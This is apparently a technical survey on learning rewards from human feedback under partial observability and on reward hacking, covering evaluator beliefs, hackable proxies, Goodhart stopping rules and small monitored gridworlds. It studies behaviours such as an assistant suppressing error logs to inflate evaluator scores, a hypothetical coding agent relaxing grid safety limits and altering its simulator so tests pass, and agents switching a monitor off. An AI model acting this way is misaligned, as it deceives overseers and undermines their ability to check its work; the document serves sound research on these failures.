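With a 50% chance of success, the best policy is to log normally, but suppressing errors looks better to the evaluator. The evaluator values a silent log at −2, the average of 1 and −5, and a visible failure at −4. The resulting policy shows deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5. Suppressing errors looks better than normal logging whenever the evaluator thinks the probability that a silent log hides a failure is below 5/6.

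More suspicion would fix that case, but it leads to overjustification when CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. The assistant should then stop after installing the drivers. But an evaluator with a suspicion of 0.9 values the silent log at −4.4, so the trained assistant attempts the CUDA installation with normal logging. The installation usually fails, and the true return is −2.5 instead of 1.

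If the chance of success is above zero but below one third, standard RLHF does not reach the best policy at any level of suspicion. Stopping always leaves a silent log. Trying CUDA with errors suppressed leaves the same silent log when it fails and a log showing success otherwise, so it always looks better than stopping.

Both failures can occur together. In another example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a Python library. By default, the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves no message. A verbose setting also records success, but the evaluator dislikes the clutter. Python alone is worth 1. If the assistant tries to add NumPy, the total is 6 for a quiet success, 5 for a verbose success and 0 for a failure. If the installation has a 50% chance of success, the default setting is best, with an expected return of 3.

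If the evaluator is 90% confident that silence means success, stopping after Python appears to be worth 5.5, so the assistant learns to stop. The evaluator overestimates this policy by 4.5. The policy also removes the slight underestimation that the default setting would have caused, so it meets both definitions. If the evaluator is only 10% confident, the assistant learns to use the verbose setting and earns 2.5.

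Lang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of simulated evaluators with different beliefs. The behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicts in the CUDA example, and did so with four exceptions in the NumPy example.

### Taking the evaluator's view into account

Standard RLHF fails here partly because it assumes that the evaluator sees everything. A learner that knew the beliefs $B$ could credit each judgement to what the evaluator thought had happened. Lang and colleagues ask how much the choices would then reveal. Their answer is that a return function $\tilde G$ produces exactly the same choices as the true one if and only if

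$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad BG'=0,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is a return function that some reward function can produce. The condition $BG'=0$ means that the change averages to zero under every belief the evaluator might hold. The set of all such $G'$ is the ambiguity, and no amount of comparison data can reduce it.

The ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator sees this log and considers both cases equally likely. A successful installation is truly worth 11 in either case, but values of 111 with errors suppressed and −89 with normal logging also average 11, so the evaluator would make the same choices. A learner that inferred those values would train the assistant to suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

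In the NumPy example, knowing the evaluator's beliefs removes the ambiguity. Silence after installing Python still has two explanations, but other logs determine the value of one of them. Doing nothing is worth 0, a failed NumPy installation without Python is worth −1, and the same failure after installing Python is worth 0. All three are plain from the log. Python must therefore add 1, so stopping after Python is worth 1. If the evaluator is 90% confident that silence means success and values the silent log at 5.5, a quiet success must be worth

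$$\frac{5.5-0.1\times 1}{0.9}=6.$$

This works because the return is a sum of rewards for separate states, and the same states appear in trajectories that the evaluator can identify.

Standard RLHF missed the best policy in four test settings. A learner that knew the simulated evaluator's beliefs found it in three of them, including a CUDA setting where the theory still predicts ambiguity. Lang and colleagues attribute the CUDA result to luck. They also construct a case in which some return functions that fit the evaluator's choices lead to worse policies than ignoring the evaluator's limited view would. Lazzati and Metelli's robust rule could help choose among the functions that fit, but only with limits on the possible rewards. In the CUDA example, the two values can be any distance apart, so the worst case has no bound.

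### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or a story is scary, rather than forming a probability for every possible sequence of events, which nobody does when reading a log of several thousand lines. The paper gives the example of an experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learning algorithm that accounted for their belief that the hand was holding the ball could attribute their approval to grasping.

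In this model, the return of a trajectory $\xi$ and the evaluator's score for an observation $o$ use the same weights $R(\omega)$ on features $\omega$:

$$G(\xi)=\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R(\omega),\qquad G_O(o)=\sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R(\omega).$$

Here $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how strongly the feature is present and $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly the evaluator believes it is present. The main theory assumes that people can report the scores $G_O(o)$ directly.

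A belief model is complete if any change to the weights that leaves every score the same also leaves every return the same. This holds whenever each trajectory's true features are a weighted sum of the feature beliefs the evaluator forms from different observations. For example, a child rates four stories −3, 1, 0 and 4, and the learner knows how much rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moralising the child perceives in each. This gives four independent equations for the four weights, with the solution −2, 2, 1 and −1. The learner can then predict how much the child would enjoy any story whose features it can measure.

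Completeness fails if the evaluator never notices a feature that matters. Suppose valid code is worth 4 and a security vulnerability is worth −10, and a reviewer misses the only vulnerability in the examples. The reviewer gives that program a 4, and any weight on vulnerabilities, even a positive one, fits the scores. Adding a second valid program whose vulnerability the reviewer notices solves the problem, because its score of −6 implies a weight of −10. The reviewer doesn't need to notice the first vulnerability, as long as the learner knows they missed it. A learner that knew the value of validity but assumed the reviewer had noticed both vulnerabilities would infer a weight of 0 from the first program and −10 from the second, and might settle on about −5.

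Instead of the exact belief model, the learner can use a more general one that covers it, meaning one that can represent every combination of returns and scores that the exact model can. Lang and Forré prove that if the covering model is complete, any weights in it that match the scores give the correct returns. However, a more general model leaves at least as much ambiguity, so completeness may require more varied examples. So far, they have only proposed building covering models from the internal features of large pretrained AI models.

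### Reactions that build up during an episode

These models assume that the evaluator's standards stay fixed throughout an episode, but a reader's patience depends on what came earlier in a text. In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) let the reward $r_h(s_h,u_h,a_h)$ at step $h$ depend on the evaluator's hidden internal state $u_h$, such as frustration or confidence that the text is heading towards a coherent answer. This state can depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode. The learner sees the environment's state and gets feedback at certain steps, but never sees $u_h$.

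Treating the whole history as the state makes the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Kausik and colleagues give algorithms that avoid this growth when the possible reward functions are not too varied. Their example of a combination lock shows why feedback during the episode helps. A six-digit lock has a million combinations, so someone who finds out only at the end whether it opens may need a million attempts. If it clicks after each correct digit, provided that all the previous ones were correct, 60 settings are enough. When some clicks are too faint to hear, the person has to repeat settings but still needs far fewer than a million.

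Learning from comparisons requires more care than learning from scores. When users see two outputs side by side, both should be good, so Kausik and colleagues measure the average regret of the pair. They prove that this regret grows linearly with the number of comparisons under a naive way of applying algorithms designed for scores, and they provide a conversion that avoids the problem.

Their language model example defines the reward as the person's satisfaction, so a person who is satisfied because of a false belief counts as a success. In the model of Lang and colleagues, the true return would reflect the error.

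### When the learner also has an incomplete view

The agent in the installation examples knows exactly what happened, but a learner may also have to infer the state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that estimates hidden states from observations using an imperfect model of the environment. The learner then fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to features calculated from those estimates.

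Leaving out logarithms and constants, the error in the learned reward is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\sqrt{\frac dN}+\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_b}}{\rho},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the number of reward features and $\epsilon_b$ bounds the average error in the learner's beliefs about the state. The factor $\rho$ reflects how flat the logistic curve can become. Four times as many comparisons halve the first term but do not directly reduce the second. To halve that one, the learner has to cut its belief error to a quarter, which requires a better model of the environment.

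The factor $\rho$ makes the guarantee weak for long or high-stakes episodes. If returns lie between −1 and 1, $1/\rho$ is about 10. If they lie between −5 and 5, $1/\rho$ is about 22,000, and the bound requires roughly five million times as many comparisons to make the first term equally small. As with clips A and B, the size of the gap is hard to estimate when the choice is nearly unanimous. This is a worst-case bound, and a learner that mostly compares similar trajectories may do much better.

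Belief errors could also build up over an episode. To rule this out, Zolnouri and Cayci assume that

$$(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)<1.$$

Here $\kappa_P$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and $\kappa_\Phi$ is the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states. Both range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. With overlaps of 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.5, and the accumulated error is at most twice the error from one step. The condition fails if the same action is certain to have different results in two different states, because $\kappa_P$ is then zero. Installing software and moving between rooms are close to this case.

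Zolnouri and Cayci also assume that people's choices follow the beliefs of a perfect reasoner with the correct model. Under this assumption only the learner makes mistakes, so the bound does not apply to an evaluator fooled by a silent log.

### Can the learner know what the evaluator believes?

The repairs above depend on knowing the evaluator's beliefs, at least approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. How small the error in the beliefs must be depends on the problem, as the NumPy example shows.

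The evaluator who is 10% confident that silence means success values the silent log at 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. A learner that assumes 15% infers that a quiet success is worth about 4.3 instead of 6. The default setting then seems to be worth 2.2, less than the 2.5 from the verbose setting, so the learner makes the same mistake as standard RLHF. If the evaluator's confidence is 90% and the learner assumes 95%, it infers a value of about 5.7 and still chooses correctly. The same error of five percentage points matters much more when the evaluator considers a quiet success unlikely, because the learner divides by that small probability.

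The learner cannot simply estimate the beliefs from the same choices. In the CUDA example, an evaluator with a suspicion of 0.5 who values a hidden failure at −5 gives the silent log a value of −2. An evaluator with a suspicion of 0.6 who does not mind concealment, and so values a hidden failure at −4, gives it the same value. The two make identical choices between all possible logs, so the learner cannot tell whether an evaluator objects to concealment or is just more suspicious.

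Evaluators' beliefs may also change during training. Lang and colleagues show that if the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$. Real evaluators fall between this ideal and never updating their beliefs. If they discovered that the assistant always suppresses errors, they would become more suspicious of silent logs, which would make suppression less rewarding. They could discover this only if someone showed them what had happened in at least some cases. A belief model fitted before the discovery would be out of date.

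Giving evaluators a complete view of some episodes reduces the need to model their beliefs. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few of these labour-intensive judgements with many easier ones based on partial views. In the CUDA example, complete records of a few installations would determine values that log comparisons could not, however many were collected. For episodes too complicated for anyone to check in full, they suggest letting evaluators question the agent about what it did, but nobody yet has a reliable way to make its answers reflect the information it has.

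## Theory of when optimising a proxy lowers the true reward

A proxy can be useful without matching the true reward exactly. Doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the best policy unchanged. Theorists have asked how far a proxy can differ from the true reward before increasing the proxy can lower the true reward, and whether limiting the optimisation prevents this.

### Hackable pairs

Skalse and colleagues give a strict test. A true reward $R$ and a proxy $\tilde R$ are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

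$$J(\pi,\tilde R)<J(\pi',\tilde R)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi,R)>J(\pi',R).$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

A pair of rewards is unhackable if the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order, or if one is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. These cases are uninteresting, and it is more useful to know whether any other pair is unhackable.

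The definition covers every pair of policies in the set, including pairs that training may never reach. Skalse and colleagues chose it because nobody can reliably predict which policies training will find. Learning algorithms often settle on a policy that does not maximise their reward, and later jump to a very different one. One simulated running robot learned to cartwheel, and did so much better than earlier policies that it broke the simulator.

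The main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a list of rooms to clean, and its return is the sum of the rewards for those rooms.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no | one more room on the proxy's list always makes up for missing the kitchen |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes | the proxy prefers the attic alone (true return 1) to the bedroom and kitchen (true return 2) |
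| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no | any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom (2.5) to the kitchen alone (3) |

Roughly, a designer can safely leave details out of a proxy if together they matter no more than any single detail it includes. Checking this requires knowing how much the omitted details matter.

A simplification is a proxy that removes some of the true reward's distinctions without adding any. Policies with different true returns may tie on the proxy but never reverse their order, and policies with equal true returns must also tie on the proxy. The proxy (1, 1, 1) simplifies the true reward (1, 1.5, 2) because it only removes the differences in value between rooms. The proxy (1, 1, 0) does not simplify the true reward (1, 1, 1), even though the pair is unhackable. Cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen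 earn the same true reward, but the proxy reward is higher for the attic.

### Why randomised policies make nearly every proxy hackable

The proxy (1, 1, 0) is no longer safe if the robot can choose how often to clean each room. Suppose it cleans each room half the time, which gives a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1.5. If it instead cleans the attic and the bedroom 60% of the time each and the kitchen 20% of the time, the proxy return rises to 1.2 but the true return falls to 1.4.

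The same thing happens in every finite MDP, because the return is a sum of rewards weighted by visits. Changing the occupancy measure by a small amount $d$ changes the true return by $R\cdot d$ and the proxy return by $\tilde R\cdot d$, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. Remove from both rewards any part that adds the same amount to every policy's return, and scale what remains to length one. If the two rewards now point in directions that differ by an angle $\theta$, let $d$ be a small multiple of $\tilde R-R$. Up to that multiple,

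$$\tilde R\cdot d=1-\cos\theta,\qquad R\cdot d=\cos\theta-1.$$

Unless $\theta$ is zero, this step raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Such a step is always possible from a policy that takes every action with positive probability. The two rewards are therefore unhackable only if they point in the same direction, which makes them equivalent.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when every stochastic policy is available, any two non-trivial rewards that are not equivalent are hackable. The result also holds when only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic policies are considered, since both sets still allow small changes in every direction.

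*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reproves the theorem with a method that also covers agents with the right reward but a wrong model of how the environment responds to their actions. Such an agent can prefer the worse of two policies because it mispredicts their outcomes.

### Safe proxies for finite sets of policies

Safe proxies exist when the agent can choose from only finitely many policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite MDP. Skalse and colleagues' original theorem on this omitted a condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* supplies. For any true reward and any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line, the corrected theorem guarantees a non-trivial proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward and cannot be hacked.

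The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, which ranks the policies in the opposite order. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, so at some point the changing reward produces its first tie without having reversed any ranking. The reward at that point is a safe proxy, as long as it does not make all the policies tie.

If the policies' visit counts lie on one line, a reward that gives the same value to two policies with different counts gives the same value to all of them. The simplest case is a robot that can only stay in the kitchen or stay in the hall. Every proxy then ranks the policies as the true reward does, reverses that ranking or ties them all. The original theorem wrongly included this case because it required only two policies with different visit counts.

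The correction is minor, but the theorem offers limited reassurance. It proves that a safe proxy exists by constructing one from the true reward, which the designer does not have. It also covers only finite sets of policies, while most modern training methods search a continuous range of stochastic policies.

### Is the definition too strict?

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", because one reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if the loss is tiny or training would never find either policy. For example, a proxy for washing dishes is hackable if some policy would leave the dishes dirty and solve climate change, but no dishwashing robot will find that policy in training. They are more concerned about simple policies with a high true return and a low proxy return. If training found one early, the designer could come to trust the proxy, and further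 optimisation could then move away from that policy.

Skalse's later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, suggests that weaker notions of safety may be enough in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a weaker notion that judges each policy against a reference policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops another for errors in the agent's model of the environment. It counts a reversal in the ranking of two policies only if their values differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in both the model and the true environment.

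A similar argument works for errors in the reward. If the proxy never differs from the true reward by more than $e$ for any state and action, then no policy's scaled return differs by more than $e$ either. The best policy for the proxy therefore loses at most $2e$ of true return per step. This guarantee requires the proxy to be accurate everywhere, including in situations the designer never thought to check.

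The guarantee can also be too loose to help when large rewards are rare. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that give a small reward for something that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. Suppose an agent can collect a prize worth 100 every 100 steps, for an average of 1 per step. A faulty proxy also gives it 5 for every step it spends at the door to the prize room. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward will stand at the door forever and earn no true reward. An error one-twentieth the size of the prize therefore removes all of the true return. A reward model makes this kind of mistake when people prefer approaching a treasure because it leads to the treasure, but the model rewards the approach itself.

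### Leaving out something valuable

Designers often leave things that are hard to measure out of a proxy. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by several attributes, and people want more of each. The proxy includes only some of them. A resource limit forces trade-offs between the attributes, and each attribute has a minimum level.

Their example is a recommender system. The designer cares about advertising revenue $A$, quality of engagement $B$, diversity of content $C$ and community well-being $D$. The true utility is $A+B+C+D$, and limited attention and screen space require

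$$A^2+B^2+C^2+D^2\le 100.$$

Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer includes only revenue ($A$) and engagement quality ($B$), so the proxy is $A+B$. Suppose that the system starts with little revenue or engagement quality and plenty of diversity and well-being, that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the optimiser changes each pair of attributes together.

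| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because raising revenue and engagement from a low level uses little of the limit. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, while raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13. The optimiser continues past the best point because it can always trade a little more diversity or well-being for revenue, and the proxy does not penalise the loss.

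Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that fully optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes the true utility below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every utility level $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

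Diminishing returns are usually why the first condition holds. If utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, and raising any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the resource, then the condition holds whenever the utility gained per unit of resource falls towards zero as an attribute grows. If the limit in the example were instead $A+B+C+D\le 20$, the trade-off would never get worse. Every allocation that used the whole limit would be worth 20, so the proxy would do no harm.

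The minimum levels matter just as much. If diversity and well-being could not fall below 3, the system would end with revenue and engagement at about 6.4 each and a true utility of 18.8, still better than at the start. The theorem is therefore a much stronger warning about omitted attributes that can become extremely bad than about those that cannot. It also assumes that the optimiser can raise the measured attributes at the expense of the others, which may be false if the attributes depend on each other.

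One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain on the proxy is also a true gain. In the example, this would prevent the harm but rule out any improvement, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units. The remedy also requires the system to avoid affecting attributes that nobody has listed.

Another remedy is to change the proxy regularly so that it covers the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. The recommender would raise revenue and engagement until all four attributes reached 5, and the designer would then stop it. This works if the system changes the attributes slowly compared with how often the designer checks, and if it never wastes resources. A wasteful system might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and in the worst case the only safe response is to switch it off at once.

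The designer must also be able to observe every attribute to choose the next proxy. If well-being was too hard to measure to include in the first proxy, it will also be hard to measure at each check, although an occasional expensive survey may be possible where continuous measurement is not.

### How optimisation turns a corner

True reward can also rise and then fall in ordinary MDPs, even without assuming diminishing returns. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

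The occupancy measures of all policies in a finite MDP form a polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy's return depends on how far its occupancy measure lies in that direction. The angle between the proxy and the true reward, taken within the space that the polytope occupies, measures how different they are. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies the same way. Any larger angle makes the pair hackable, and its size is a measure of how hackable the pair is.

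Suppose an optimiser starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first it moves straight in the proxy's direction, and the true return also rises if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true return. The path may turn several times. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance and the true return becomes more likely to fall.

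In a one-state problem small enough to check by hand, a robot divides its time between an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The proxy rewards are 3, 2 and 0, and the true rewards are 2, 3 and 0. The polytope is a triangle, and the angle between the rewards is about 38 degrees.

| Point on the path | Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
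| Turn | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Before the turn, the robot mostly cuts its time in the kitchen, which has no value under either reward. After the turn, it can raise the proxy only by moving time from the bedroom to the attic, which lowers the true reward.

### When to stop

Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to decide when an optimiser should stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. If the optimiser is moving at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy, it could be moving at an angle of up to $\varphi+\theta$ to the true reward. The true return cannot fall as long as this sum is at most 90 degrees, which is the same as requiring $\cos\varphi\ge\sin\theta$. The optimiser should therefore stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

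$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1},\tilde R)-J(\pi_i,\tilde R)}{\lVert\mu_{\pi_{i+1}}-\mu_{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin\theta\,\lVert M\tilde R\rVert.$$

The left-hand side is the proxy gain per unit of distance between occupancy measures. On the right, $M\tilde R$ is the part of the proxy that can affect comparisons between policies, and the double bars denote length. The paper's pseudocode reverses this inequality, but its formal result states it correctly.

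In the three-room example, the length of $M\tilde R$ is about 2.16, so an angle of 38 degrees gives a threshold of about 1.34. The proxy gain per unit of distance is 2.16 before the turn and 0.71 after it, so the robot stops at the turn and keeps a true return of 2.4. If the designer could guarantee an angle of at most 19 degrees, the robot could continue under the rule, because no true reward within that angle of the proxy would fall after the turn.

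Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in grids, random MDPs with up to 512 states, and tree-shaped problems. They drew pairs of random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies at different distances from it. As they optimised the proxy harder, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The effect therefore occurs without carefully chosen examples, but the percentage depends on how they drew the rewards and environments, so it does not estimate how often real proxies fail.

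The stopping rule prevented every such fall but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any true reward within the allowed angle might fall, even when most would keep rising. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

The rule also requires a reliable value of the angle $\theta$. If the designer underestimates it, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Estimating $\theta$ directly requires some access to the true reward, such as expert scores for a sample of policies. In large problems, the designer must also estimate the occupancy measures from trial runs, which takes substantial resources and adds noise.

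### How much information a safe proxy needs

A very capable agent may not stop early, so the proxy itself has to be good enough. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to convey about the true reward to make the proxy safe. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its proxy penalises power cuts and failed simulation tests. Most power cuts come from protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the safety limits that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The proxy improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

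In the model, the rewards depend only on the outcome, which is everything the agent will observe in the future. The agent learns how its environment works and then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The true reward of an outcome lies between −1 and 1.

The result compares a safety threshold $v$ with a baseline $b$. The baseline is the average true reward that results when a capable agent optimises a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants, plus half the standard deviation. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be close to zero, since such an agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. The threshold is above $b$, but no higher than the average true reward of the best policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. An example of such a policy is the behaviour of an untrained robot that falls over and lies still,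 which achieves nothing but does little harm.

The attainability of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might be in. Let $p$ be the highest attainability of any outcome. If the agent's average true reward is at least $v$, the proxy must carry at least

$$\frac1p\left(v\log_2\frac vb+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}\right)$$

bits of information about the true reward. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution. It also assumes that what the designer wants is unrelated to what the agent can achieve.

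With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 2.33 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes.

The factor $1/p$ arises because the designer writes the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which each outcome is randomly assigned to one of a million groups. The agent can reach only the outcomes in one group, and the designer does not know which group. In most groups, the outcome that the proxy ranks highest must therefore be a good one. Identifying a good outcome takes about 2.33 bits per group, and because rewards are independent, information about one group does not help with another.

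### Is 290 kilobytes prohibitive?

A reward model with billions of parameters can store far more than 290 kilobytes, but collecting that much information from human comparisons would be harder. Each answer carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. If people picked the better clip 73% of the time, as they did with clips A and B, each answer would carry at most 0.16 bits, and the minimum would rise to about 15 million comparisons. This would be expensive but feasible for a large company. The figure is only a lower bound, and a proxy with that much information could still be unsafe.

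The result changes in direct proportion to $1/p$:

| Highest attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 bits |
| one in a thousand | 290 bytes |
| one in a million | 290 kilobytes |
| one in a billion | 290 megabytes |
| one in a trillion | 290 gigabytes |

Marklund and colleagues believe the real requirement is far larger. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, since an outcome is a long stream of data. They also think a proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

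The terabytes would have to come from the expression in brackets, which grows only with the logarithm of $1/b$. Reducing $b$ from 0.01 to one in a million raises the expression from 2.3 bits to 9. To reach a terabyte, $b$ would have to be about $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. It could conceivably be that small if outcomes are raw streams of data, because nearly all possible streams are noise. But independence would then mean that two streams differing by a single character had unrelated rewards, which is hard to accept.

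Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups, with equal rewards within each group and independent rewards across groups. The formula stays the same, except that $p$ is now the highest probability with which the agent can reach some outcome in a group. They argue that this version may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments.

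Grouping outcomes helps less when they tend to be attainable in the same environments. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million. If they are all attainable in the same environments, $p$ is still one in a million and the proxy needs 2.3 million bits. If they are attainable independently, the agent can reach at least one of them in about 63% of environments, and the bound drops to 3.7 bits. Real tasks probably fall between these extremes. A doctor can bring about "the patient recovers" in many ways, and if one treatment is unavailable another may still work, so a goal like this seems closer to the independent case.

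The theorem also requires the designer to fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. In the simple case with a million groups, a designer who could wait to find out which group was attainable would need to supply only about 2.33 bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent keep learning what the designer wants, through feedback and questions, as it acts. They have not yet proved when this is enough to avoid catastrophe. The approach would require feedback that the agent cannot distort and evaluators who can tell what happened.

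### A little optimisation can still help

Even a proxy that would be catastrophic to optimise fully can be useful if the agent optimises it only a little. Marklund and colleagues model this with an agent that starts from $P_0$, a uniform distribution over the policies that look best before anyone knows the environment or the true reward. It then chooses the distribution $P$ that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\pi\sim P}\big[J(\pi,\tilde R)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0),$$

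where $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ is the expected proxy reward of policy $\pi$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $P$ has moved from $P_0$, and $\lambda$ controls how hard the agent optimises. The solution multiplies the starting probability of each policy by $e^{\lambda J(\pi,\tilde R)}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

They prove that however little information the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit and some positive $\lambda$ give a higher average true reward than the starting policies. This requires only that the starting policies sometimes differ in true reward when the environment and true reward are fixed. A small amount of optimisation changes the average true reward by about $\lambda$ times the covariance between the proxy and the true reward among the starting policies, so it helps if policies that score higher on the proxy tend to have even slightly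 higher true reward.

Optimising a proxy a little can raise the true reward, while optimising it further lowers it. Suppose nearly half the starting policies have a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0.4, and nearly half have a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.6. One in a million exploits a flaw in the proxy and gets a proxy reward of 10 but a true reward of 0.

| $\lambda$ | Probability of exploiting the flaw | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
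|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 99% | 9.9 | 0.005 |

The theorem guarantees that a suitable $\lambda$ exists but gives no method for finding it, and the proxy's average rises at every step in this table. The designer might be suspicious of the jump from 0.84 to 9.9, but would need some measurement of the true reward to tell whether the jump came from a flaw in the proxy or a real improvement.

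## Experiments in small worlds with hidden rewards

In a world with a few dozen states, researchers can work out the best policy exactly and check whether an agent finds it. Parisi and colleagues began with a grid of nine cells. The agent starts in the top-left cell and moves left, right, up or down until it reaches a goal or has taken 50 steps. The goal gives a reward of 1, penalty cells give −10 and all other cells give 0. There are three tasks:

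- **Simple** has no penalty cells. At each step, the agent can pay a fee of 0.2 to see its reward.
- **Penalty** adds penalty cells and keeps the same fee.
- **Button** also has penalty cells, but the agent cannot ask. It switches the monitor on or off by pushing against the bottom wall in the bottom-right cell, and it pays 0.2 for every step with the monitor on. The monitor starts on or off at random.

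In Simple and Penalty, the best policy is to walk safely to the goal and never ask. In Button, if the monitor starts on, the agent should also switch it off on the way.

### Five ways to treat an unseen reward

All the agents use Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$. Each value estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After a step with reward $r$ that leads to state $s'$, the agent moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

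$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

When the monitor hides the reward, $r$ is missing from this formula. Parisi and colleagues compared five ways of handling the missing reward. They ran each one 100 times with different random seeds, and each settled on the behaviour below within 10,000 steps.

| Treatment of an unseen reward | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | asks only on the step into the goal | walks over penalty cells without asking | presses the button and walks over penalty cells |
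| Skip the update | asks at every step | asks at every step | moves at random while the monitor is off |
| Two value tables, combined jointly | best policy | best policy | pushes against the wall in the starting corner while the monitor is on |
| Two value tables, used in sequence | best policy | best policy | never switches the monitor off |
| Learned reward model | best policy | best policy | best policy |

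Counting unseen rewards as zero produced the error described earlier, and counting them as −10 made the agent seek monitoring constantly, as the theory predicts. Counting them as 1 made the agent avoid the goal to keep collecting imaginary rewards. In the Button environment, this agent walked around the penalty cells on its way to switch the monitor off, then stopped avoiding them.

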